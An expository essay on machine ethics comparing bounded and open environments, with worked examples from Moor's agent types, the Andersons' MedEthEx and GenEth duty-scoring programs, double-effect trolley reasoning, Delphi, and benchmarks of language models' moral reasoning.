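# Moral decisions by machines: bounded cases and open environments

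## What it means for a machine to make a moral decision

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Writers in the field also call it robot ethics, machine morality or artificial morality. They hope to build an artificial moral agent, which is a robot or program that makes moral decisions and acts on them. The term leaves open whether the agent is conscious or can bear blame. Computer ethics, a neighbouring field, concerns what people do with computers.

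According to a common view, a machine can reach morally right decisions by its own processing as long as the case has clear bounds, but not in open and changing surroundings. The philosopher James Moor wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that computers "work best in well-defined domains, and not very well in open, unpredictable environments". Allen, Wallach and Smit had already named the achievable kind of machine ethics "bounded morality" in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006). A machine of this sort behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints that its designers predicted.

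People usually cite three shortcomings to explain why machines struggle with moral decisions in open environments. Machines' sensors deliver unlabelled pixels and sound waves, from which they must work out, for example, that a patient is frightened. They lack the background knowledge that lets people see why something matters. They also generalise poorly beyond the cases they have learned. Moor, writing in 2009, thought the lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to machines making moral decisions, but he expected robots to do well enough in a limited set of situations. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce text of their own, now serve as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. The models' training text covers a great deal of what Moor's robots did not know,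 so perhaps only some of the three limits still hold.

The running example here is a care robot that brings an elderly woman her morning tablet, which she refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again later or tell a nurse. She may come to harm if it accepts, but pressing her or reporting her interferes with a choice that is hers to make. A Yale Scientific profile of the ethicist Wendell Wallach gives a patient's refusal of medicine as an example of a situation that a robot's designers can foresee and program for. Whether they can depends on how much the robot has to understand about the woman's situation that morning.

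### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor sorts machines into four categories by the role ethics plays in what they do. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks balances and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, determines what to do, and resolves conflicts between principles in a reasonable way. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also makes these judgements but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are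 about something).

The woman's care could involve all four kinds of agent. An alarm clock that rings when her pills are due is an impact agent. A dispenser that will not release a second dose within six hours is an implicit agent, because its makers considered the risk of overdose and the dispenser only follows the limit they set. The care robot becomes an explicit agent if it represents her refusal, the harm of a missed dose and the respect due to her choice, and selects its action by weighing them. A nurse is a full agent.

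The line between the dispenser and the robot is less sharp than the labels suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of his essay, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. If designers give the dispenser an exception for severe pain, then another for patients with weak kidneys, at some point it starts to look like a machine that weighs considerations. The classification has still lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

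Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents. He considered full agents too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being, and implicit agents too modest. He defended this choice largely by comparison with chess. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and nobody says that a lack of free will prevents it from playing championship chess. Moor added that people might need free will to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers could build a robot that resists both from the start. On responsibility, he argued that people could treat a malfunctioning robot as the cause of what it did and repair it, without praising or punishing it.

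The comparison with chess programs answers the demand that a machine be conscious to make a moral decision. It is a weaker ground for optimism, because chess is unusually well bounded. The rules fix every legal move, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Allen and colleagues themselves note that a good chess computer wins games, but that it is harder to specify what a good multipurpose robot does when a stranger needs help and its owner is waiting. The chess program therefore supports the common view's optimism about bounded cases but doesn't address its pessimism about open environments.

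There is also a practical reason to leave consciousness and responsibility aside. Allen and colleagues disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agreed that engineers could work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer. They observe that neither a toaster that catches fire nor an autonomous system that unknowingly does harm is to blame, but that this does not protect the people the system might hurt. Some philosophers, including Wandmacher (2016) in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, refuse to call such machines agents, but a machine that is not an agent in that sense can still respond well or badly when someone refuses a tablet.

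### Functional morality

Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), place machines along two dimensions. Autonomy is what a machine can do without a person directing it. Ethical sensitivity is how far it can use morally relevant facts as inputs. A hammer has neither. Yale Scientific adds the example of a thermostat, which senses temperature and can turn on a furnace by itself, though this illustrates sensitivity better than ethical sensitivity because temperature is not in itself a moral matter. A machine can rank high on one dimension and low on the other. An autopilot flies an aircraft for hours but takes in almost no morally relevant information, while a program that advises on cases in medical ethics may regularly handle moral considerations but have no power to act on them.

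Wallach and Allen call the low end operational morality, where the moral significance of a machine's behaviour comes entirely from the people who design and use it. Functional morality is further up and is the ability to assess and respond to moral considerations, whatever the system's inner life. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach says the threshold depends on what designers can predict. As long as they can foresee every situation, they can write the right response in advance: if she refuses, wait an hour and ask again; after a second refusal, call the nurse. Once they can no longer predict how the system will behave with new inputs, it has to process a range of moral considerations itself when choosing what to do.

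A machine can make moral decisions within fixed bounds, provided that it computes its verdict from the features of the case and does not look it up in a list of finished answers. Its designers may seem to have made these decisions already by foreseeing the kinds of thing that can matter, but that is a much smaller job than foreseeing every combination of them. Twenty features that can each be present or absent yield over a million possible situations, and a designer can list all twenty features without considering each situation. Similarly, a chess programmer knows every rule but cannot say what the program will play on move thirty.

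The philosopher Joris Graff distinguishes weak and strong forms of functional morality. A system is functionally moral in the weak sense if it can assess and respond to moral considerations in a limited range of situations, and in the strong sense if it can do so across a wide range. The care robot would be functionally moral in the weak sense if it handled refusals of medicine well but could not deal with a visitor's request to see the patient's records. Moor thought robots could become good decision-makers in limited situations, but in 2007 he called the chance of competence over a wide range in the near future "undoubtedly small". In Graff's terms, the common view is that machines can be functionally moral in the weak sense but not the strong one.

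### Performance and competence

A machine can give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose two care robots work on similar wards for a year. Patients refuse only vitamin tablets, and both robots accept every refusal, so their records are identical and faultless. One robot represents how much harm a missed dose would do, and would call the nurse over a missed blood thinner. The other has one rule, to do what the patient says. The year's records don't show this difference, but it would appear the first time a patient refused a blood thinner, when only the first robot would call the nurse.

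*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Here, moral competence means a reliable capacity to reach right decisions for relevant reasons, including in cases the machine has not yet met, because the point of asking for competence is to know what a machine will do next. Both robots have performed well, but only the first has any claim to competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) starts from a less demanding definition of moral competence, the ability to act in accordance with moral principles.

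The difference matters most where the stakes are high and nobody can test every case beforehand. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote the *Nature* paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. According to his university, he and his co-authors regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. The university's example is allocating organs for transplant.

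Testing whether a machine has competence is harder than defining competence. Moor proposed two tests, comparing a robot's decisions with people's and asking the robot to justify its decisions, and preferred the second because people disagree so often about ethics. That preference was sensible when a machine could justify a decision only by reporting the rules it had applied, but a language model can write a persuasive justification whether or not the considerations in it affected the answer. Snoswell and colleagues find that existing evaluations still concentrate on whether models match human judgements.

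### Bounded, open and dynamic

In a bounded case, someone has fixed the options, the morally relevant features and the standard of correctness before the machine decides. A morally relevant feature is a fact that counts for or against an action. The patient's refusal of the drug is a bounded case if the designers have permitted three responses, listed the relevant features (the harm of a missed dose, the good the drug does, whether the patient understands what she is refusing) and settled how to tell which response is right for any combination of those features.

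An open environment is a setting where nobody has listed in advance every kind of object, person, event or option that can turn up. The same bedroom becomes an open environment once the robot must cope with whatever happens in it. The woman may be refusing the tablet because it is a different colour today and she suspects a mix-up, or because she is fasting. Her neighbour may offer to take it for her.

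A dynamic environment changes while the machine decides, partly in response to what the machine does. This is different from openness, though people often confuse the two because a busy street or a hospital ward has both properties. Suppose the woman writes a letter explaining her refusal, and a program has all night to consider it. The situation is open because the letter may contain any reason, including one that no designer thought of, but it isn't dynamic, since nothing in the letter will change before morning. A pump that delivers a painkiller, and must balance pain relief against the danger of slowing the patient's breathing, can face a dynamic environment that isn't open. Its two settings and the three quantities it measures are all known in advance, but the measurements change from minute to minute because of what the pump has just done.

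The two difficulties need different remedies, because a faster processor can't supply a reason missing from the list of features, and a complete list doesn't help if the facts are out of date by the time the machine acts. Moor's own favourite example shows how easily both can arise in a supposedly limited domain. He suggested that a robot without common sense might do well enough at distributing aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, where the human effort had failed badly. But conditions in a flooded city keep changing, and any list of relevant considerations may be incomplete. The task becomes bounded only after somebody has reduced it to a table of requests, stocks and locations, and it stays bounded only while the table remains accurate.

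### The steps of a decision

A machine has work to do before it can reach a moral verdict. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, writes that a roboticist would want to know which sensors and memory the system needs, how it will integrate its information into an adequate representation of the situation, which responses the builders can hardwire, and how it will recognise a challenge that calls for deliberation. A decision has four steps. The machine receives input from sensors or as text, describes the situation in terms of its morally relevant features, derives a verdict from that description, and acts.

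For the care robot, the input is a microphone signal, a camera image and a medication record. The description might be that the patient has refused, understands the consequences, and would suffer moderate harm from a missed dose. The verdict is to ask again in an hour. The action is to leave, wait and return, but meanwhile she may fall asleep or get worse. The limits in the common view affect different steps. Poor perception causes errors in the input and the description. Thin background knowledge causes errors in the description, because the machine lacks the information that a tablet's colour could matter. Poor generalisation can cause errors in the description or the verdict, and a changing scene can make a sound verdict wrong before the action is complete.

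Allen and colleagues tell a story that shows an error at the second step. Allen drove from Texas to California and did not use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast, where a petrol pump rejected it. The company's computer had flagged the account as suspicious because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home and no trail of purchases led there. Its data were correct, and the suspicion was reasonable given those data, but its description of the situation left out the possibility that the customer had driven across the country and paid some other way. Allen explained this by telephone to a human agent, who removed the flag.

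Tests of language models give better evidence that description and verdict are separate skills. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reviews two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In the first, models and people without training in ethics responded to standard vignettes from published datasets. The models generally did better, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions of moral competence. In the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and didn't mark them with morally loaded words. Several models did significantly worse than the people on these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying the salient features. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But a standard vignette still supplies much of the description in advance, so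 a good score on it mostly measures skill at reaching a verdict.

Designers have broadly three ways to supply the missing skills, including top-down and bottom-up design. In top-down design, they build in moral rules or principles, and the machine derives its verdicts from them. The standing objection is that no finite set of rules captures every morally relevant feature and its weight, a thesis called uncodifiability. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended a version of this thesis in an exchange under Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). In bottom-up design, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples or from reward, somewhat as children do. Designers do not have to write the rules, but they have difficulty steering the learning towards an explicitly ethical goal. Both approaches also face the frame problem, which is how to determine which facts are relevant to a decision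 without checking all of them.

Hybrid designs combine rules with learning, and Wallach expects artificial moral agents to need both. For example, the care robot's makers might prohibit it from ever forcing a tablet on anyone, but let it learn from the nurses how long to wait before asking again.

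## Deciding bounded cases with explicit duties and rules

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several programs for dilemmas much like the care robot's. The first, Jeremy, is named after Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the user rates how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, from +2 to -2, and enters how likely that result is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, an action that is very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to mildly upset another scores 2 × 0.8 - 1 × 0.5 = 1.1.

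The sums are easy, but most ethicists reject Bentham's theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. The Andersons preferred the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross offered only intuition as a way to tell which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons therefore collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a machine find a principle that fits the ethicists' answers.

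### Scoring a refusal of treatment

The program MedEthEx advises on one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommended, and the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: preventing harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy.

Each action receives a score for each duty, from -2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On harm, -2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for benefit work the same way, with the patient's quality of life in place of harm. Trying again always scores -1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A refusal is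 fully autonomous if the patient understands the consequences well enough and is free from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

Anderson and her colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases. The last column below gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | Right action | Difference |
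|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | -4, -4, +3 |
| A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0, -2, +2 |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer | Try again | +2, +2, -2 |
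| A patient whose facial growth has made him an outcast refuses safe surgery, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0, +4, -2 |

### Learning the principle

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Its examples are the four cases and four counterexamples made by swapping the right and wrong actions. The learner starts with the most general rule, that every action is preferable to every other. It then sets minimum differences for the three duties and raises them until no counterexample satisfies the rule. If this also excludes a correct case, the learner adds another clause to cover it. At the end, every correct case satisfies at least one clause and no counterexample satisfies any.

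MedEthEx produced four clauses. An action is preferable to its alternative if the differences between their scores meet every minimum in at least one row. A minimum of -4 imposes no restriction, because no difference can be lower. The names are only labels.

| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | -4 | -4 | +3 |
| Low stakes | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Harm | +1 | -4 | -2 |
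| Great benefit | -4 | +3 | -2 |

The worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either risk some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

Suppose the elderly woman refuses her tablet because it is a different colour and she suspects a mix-up, but the pharmacy has changed its supplier. A missed dose would do her some harm, and the tablet has no other benefit. Her refusal rests on a mistake, so it is not fully autonomous. Trying again scores +1 on harm, 0 on benefit and -1 on autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores -1, 0 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives +2, 0 and -2, which satisfies the harm clause, so the robot should try again.

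If she understands the risk and refuses because she is fasting for religious reasons, accepting scores +2 on autonomy. The difference in favour of trying again becomes +2, 0, -3, which satisfies none of the clauses. The difference in favour of accepting is -2, 0, +3, which satisfies the full autonomy clause, so a change of one point on one duty has reversed the verdict.

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues argue that this can't capture the relationships between duties, and the four training cases prove it. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b* and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *b* > *a*. Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative. But the virus case requires *a* > *b* and the surgery case requires 2*b* > *a*, which imply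 2*a* > *a*, so *a* must also be positive, which is a contradiction. A large enough weight on autonomy would protect every fully autonomous refusal, including those that ethicists think a doctor should challenge.

The result is slightly at odds with Ross's theory. In the discussion *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson says that no duty is absolute and that a stronger duty can override any other. But in MedEthEx's dilemma, the learned principle always requires respecting a fully autonomous refusal, even when the patient will probably die. Many doctors would agree with that requirement, but it shows that a learned principle can be stricter than the theory behind it.

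### Checking every case

The dilemma is small enough to check completely. A patient who refuses treatment can risk no harm, some harm or severe harm, can lose no benefit, some benefit or a large one, and can be fully autonomous in refusing or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The published clauses give exactly one answer in each. Under them, the worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the worker should accept the two that risk no harm and lose at most a small benefit, and challenge the remaining seven. The Andersons took the correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own project's ethicist, and they believe these answers reflect a general consensus.

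The number of conceivable cases is larger. If two actions can each score from -2 to +2 on a duty, the difference between them can take nine values, from -4 to +4. With three duties, two actions can differ in 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways. Suppose one action would prevent severe harm, another would greatly improve someone's life, and they are equal on autonomy. The first action is preferable under the harm clause, but the second is preferable under the great benefit clause. A computer can check all 729 differences in an instant, and the clauses contradict each other in this way for 150 of them.

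None of these contradictions can arise in MedEthEx's own dilemma, because preventing harm and doing good never conflict there. They would matter to anyone who reused the principle to choose between two patients. Michael Anderson suggests in *Towards Moral Machines* that a machine facing closely tied duties can pick either action when time runs out. That is reasonable for a real tie, but a contradiction between clauses may only mean that nobody has supplied the relevant training case.

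Each new duty multiplies the number of differences by nine. Four duties give 6,561 differences, Ross's full list of seven gives almost 4.8 million, and ten give about 3.5 billion. With twenty, a computer checking a million differences a second would need almost 400,000 years to check them all. Programmers can often find contradictions without listing every difference, by comparing the minimums in each pair of clauses. They have no similar shortcut for checking whether the answers are right, which requires people willing to judge the cases.

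### From advice to action

MedEthEx gives advice to a person, who can ignore it. The Andersons reused its principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and acts on its own verdicts. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the same information about the dose's benefits. EthEl increases the scores for harm and benefit as the hours pass. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to staying silent, and if the patient ignores the reminder, it contacts the doctor once notifying is preferable to waiting. Notifying the doctor corresponds to trying again in MedEthEx.

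In both systems the designers chose the duties beforehand. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a more general program that builds its list of features in dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no features. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is right and names the features that matter, and GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite right answers, GenEth flags the contradiction. Unless one of the original answers was wrong, the ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

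The Andersons illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave her alone. The two actions differ only in how much they respect her autonomy, so GenEth learns a principle about autonomy alone. In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. GenEth now adds a clause that makes an action preferable if it better keeps the car in its lane. After six cases, the principle has five clauses covering lanes, collisions, speed, autonomy and imminent harm to people.

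These clauses fit all six cases, but they contradict each other in an easy seventh. Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian. Under one clause, taking control is preferable simply because it would keep the car in its lane. Under another, leaving the driver in control is preferable simply because it would prevent imminent harm to a person. The Andersons acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system should do, and expect more cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could remove this contradiction by adding the pedestrian case, but only after thinking of it.

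Anderson and Anderson report in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that GenEth produced a principle for when a robot should notify a supervisor that a patient has refused medication. The robot should notify if doing so scores at least one point better on preventing harm or at least three points better on benefit. A gain of two points on preventing harm is therefore enough, but a gain of two points on benefit, as when the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, is too little to justify overriding her choice. The Andersons ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions using an ethical principle.

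### Comparing GenEth with ethicists

To test GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, including a majority on every question.

This is a good result, but the test was easier than it sounds. About 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had trained on. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 responses, or 85%, and one of them agreed only 75% of the time. Disagreement was most common over refusals of treatment, the same dilemma that MedEthEx handles. The Andersons suggest that wording the questions to show the ethical features more clearly could raise agreement. If so, some of the disagreement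 was about how to describe a case, which people have to do for GenEth.

Few designers have worked on clinical ethics since. METHAD, a more recent adviser, starts from the same principles of biomedical ethics but replaces the logical clauses with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causal links between features of a medical case. Machine ethics as a whole is also a small field. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up other work by the authors they found, and identified 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They included unbuilt designs if the description was detailed enough to build from.

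### The trolley problem and double effect

The Andersons' programs infer a principle from verdicts. A purely top-down design starts with the principle instead. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which concerns actions that have both good and bad effects. In a common version, such an action is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
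3. The bad effect is not a means to the good effect.
4. The good effect sufficiently outweighs the bad one.

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the doctrine in a logic that can express beliefs, intentions and obligations, so that a program can prove whether an action is permissible. Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel included it in HERA, a system that represents a situation as variables linked by cause and effect and can evaluate the same action under several ethical principles.

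The usual test case is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. A machine that controls the switch can apply the conditions in order. Operating a switch is not on its list of forbidden actions. Its goal is to save the five, and the worker's death is not among its goals. To check whether his death is a means to that goal, the machine can remove him from its model and change nothing else. The five still survive, so his death does not save them. If each life counts as one, saving five and losing one gives a balance of +4. All four conditions hold, so the machine may divert the trolley.

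In a well-known variation, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. The balance is still +4. But if the machine removes the man from its model, nothing stops the trolley and the five die, so the collision that kills him is a means of saving them. The action therefore fails the third condition, and the machine must not push him. Jeremy's arithmetic couldn't distinguish these two cases because it includes only pleasure and displeasure.

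The derivation works because the example is well bounded. The machine has exact information about how many people are on each track and what the switch will do, whereas a car about to crash would have only probabilities. The machine's designers also have to specify which actions are wrong in themselves and how much good is sufficient.

### What a formal proof establishes

Testing a program on sample cases can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property in every situation its model allows. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a seminar held in 2016, Fisher, List and colleagues describe the goal as proving that an autonomous system's actions stay within the bounds of moral behaviour for its context. They see the possibility of such a proof as a clear advantage of systems that represent moral reasoning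 in symbols. A system that learns its verdicts from many examples may be unable to explain them, and its designers have to rely more on testing.

Checking MedEthEx's 18 cases proved, for example, that the program never recommends challenging a fully autonomous refusal. Larger systems have too many states to check by hand, so engineers use model checking, in which software explores every state that a model of the program can reach. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied it to programs that choose between plans using a ranking of ethical principles. They aim to prove that the program never selects a plan when another available plan violates only less serious principles.

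Such a proof assumes that the principles are ranked correctly, that each plan is correctly labeled with the principles it violates, that the program's information about the world is true, and that the model includes everything that can happen. If somebody records the fasting woman's refusal as less than fully autonomous, the care robot will try to change her mind, which the proof appeared to rule out. The proof is still valid, because it covers only refusals that the robot's data describe as fully autonomous.

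Participants in the seminar wanted some systems, such as driverless cars, to carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decisions. After an accident, investigators could use the record to find out whether the program had reasoned badly or started from false information.

### Correct reasoning and correct standards

People contributed a great deal to these decisions. For MedEthEx, they chose the two options and the three duties, explained how to score the duties, and supplied the right answers for training. Each user then answers questions about the patient, and the program works out the scores from the answers. MedEthEx produced the clauses and applied them to cases it hadn't seen. This is real moral processing in the sense of the last section, since nobody had written down the other fourteen answers for it to look up, but it begins only after people have described the situation.

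In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to using ethicists' intuitions as the standard. They cite evidence that people's moral intuitions are inconsistent and swayed by irrelevant circumstances, and argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions. Still, a program that learns from experts will reproduce any mistake the experts share, and comparing its answers with those of more experts may not reveal the mistake.

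Hooker and Kim also criticise how the Andersons score autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please ten thousand shareholders. To forbid this, they argue, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at -10,001, although -2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a strong objection to adding up scores, but it has less force against MedEthEx's clauses, which already protect a fully autonomous refusal whatever the scores for harm and benefit.

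Their own proposal is to test the reasons for an action. Under this test, lying for convenience is wrong because a person could not rationally believe that the lie would still work if everyone with the same reasons lied too. Nobody would believe such lies. A machine that applied this test would not need ethicists' verdicts, but somebody would have to tell it what the reasons are and what would happen if everyone acted on them. Its designers would also have to choose this standard over others.

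The trolley problem shows how much a machine's decision can depend on the ethical theory it follows. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, work through a version in which a railway's control system must decide whether to switch tracks. A utilitarian system switches because one death is better than five. A system that applies egoism on the railway company's behalf also switches, because five deaths would bring worse publicity and hurt profits more. A system that follows the Ten Commandments refuses because switching is a direct killing. A Kantian system also refuses, because switching treats the one worker on the other track as a mere means of saving the others.

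The Kantian verdict conflicts with the double-effect derivation, in which the worker's death was not a means because the five would have survived without him. Both programs could pass formal verification, since each correctly applies its own definition of using someone as a means, but verification can't settle which definition is right. It can also be hard to tell which ethical theory a machine follows. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify the theory behind each machine, and after several rounds of discussion the three still couldn't agree on four of the papers.

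The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists really disagree. This is sensible for MedEthEx, which can leave a difficult case to the doctor. It does not help the railway's control system, which has no time to consult anyone. Hooker and Kim, like Tolmeijer and colleagues, point out that declining to act is also a choice. If the designers have the system leave the switch alone until philosophers agree, five people die, as they would under the Kantian system.

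## Learning moral verdicts from examples, and extending them to new cases

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases, which people had first reduced to scores for three duties. Most bottom-up systems learn from far more cases and take each one as ordinary text. Their designers hope the system will learn from the examples which considerations guided the people who judged them, including ones those people couldn't have stated as rules.

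### Fitting a function to labelled cases

Suppose the care robot's makers collect 5,000 refusals of medicine, and experienced nurses label each one "accept" or "try again". The makers choose a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The function takes a description of a case and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the robot should try again. The parameters are random at first. A training program runs the function on each case, compares the estimate with the nurses' label and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the estimates match most of the labels. The makers then freeze the parameters, and the robot uses the function on refusals that no nurse has labelled.

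The function has to be flexible, because no fixed weights for harm, benefit and autonomy fit even MedEthEx's four training cases. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, so the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, harm can count for a lot when a patient is confused but for nothing when she has decided freely. But a large enough network can also memorise its labels, so a good fit to the training cases proves little about new cases. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled cases to test the network on.

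### From Guarini's network to Delphi

The philosopher Marcello Guarini described an early example in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, labelled acceptable or unacceptable according to students' judgements. He was following up a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, the defender of uncodifiability, that such networks might show how people could learn morality without principles. The network could classify cases outside its training set although nobody had given it a principle. Guarini concluded that a learner might classify cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case after deciding their first verdict was wrong.

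Fifteen years later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, which gives a short verdict on almost any everyday situation a user types in. The researchers started from Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model that specialised in answering common-sense questions, and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers. On examples held back from this collection, Delphi gave the right verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model without this moral training.

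Delphi's verdicts often changed correctly when a few extra words changed the moral character of an act. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labeled throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude. A list of forbidden words could not produce these verdicts, and the training data probably did not contain all of them.

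The score of 92.8% measures agreement with the crowd workers, whether or not they were right. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model for this reason, and they acknowledge that it has pervasive biases and inconsistencies. Delphi would score higher by repeating a prejudice that most of the crowd workers shared. The test questions came from the collection that Delphi had learned from, while the public sent its online demonstration more than four million questions of their own. Some users found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it made everybody happy. Happiness usually counts in favour of an action, so Delphi seems to have extended a sound pattern to a case where it doesn't apply.

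### Language models on written dilemmas

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's poor result as evidence that machines need explicit moral lessons. Later language models weakened that conclusion. They handle moral questions far better, even though most of their training has nothing to do with ethics. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

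These ratings show how advice strikes its readers, who may be impressed by fluent and balanced prose. A letter to an advice column also makes the task easier, since the writer has already decided which facts matter and explained why they are troubling. Most research has this limitation. When Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models, they found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. (Models did worse when Kilov and colleagues left the features unmarked.)

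Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to score the reasoning instead of the verdict. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes something good reasoning should include or avoid, with a weight from -3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checks the reasoning against each criterion. In effect, the score is the percentage of the total weight, ignoring signs, that the response earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. For example, if the weights are +3, +2 and -3, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 out of 8, or 75.

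The 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested satisfied, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for weighing, but the scores in its table average 47.9%.) A model's scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning didn't predict how well it would meet these criteria.

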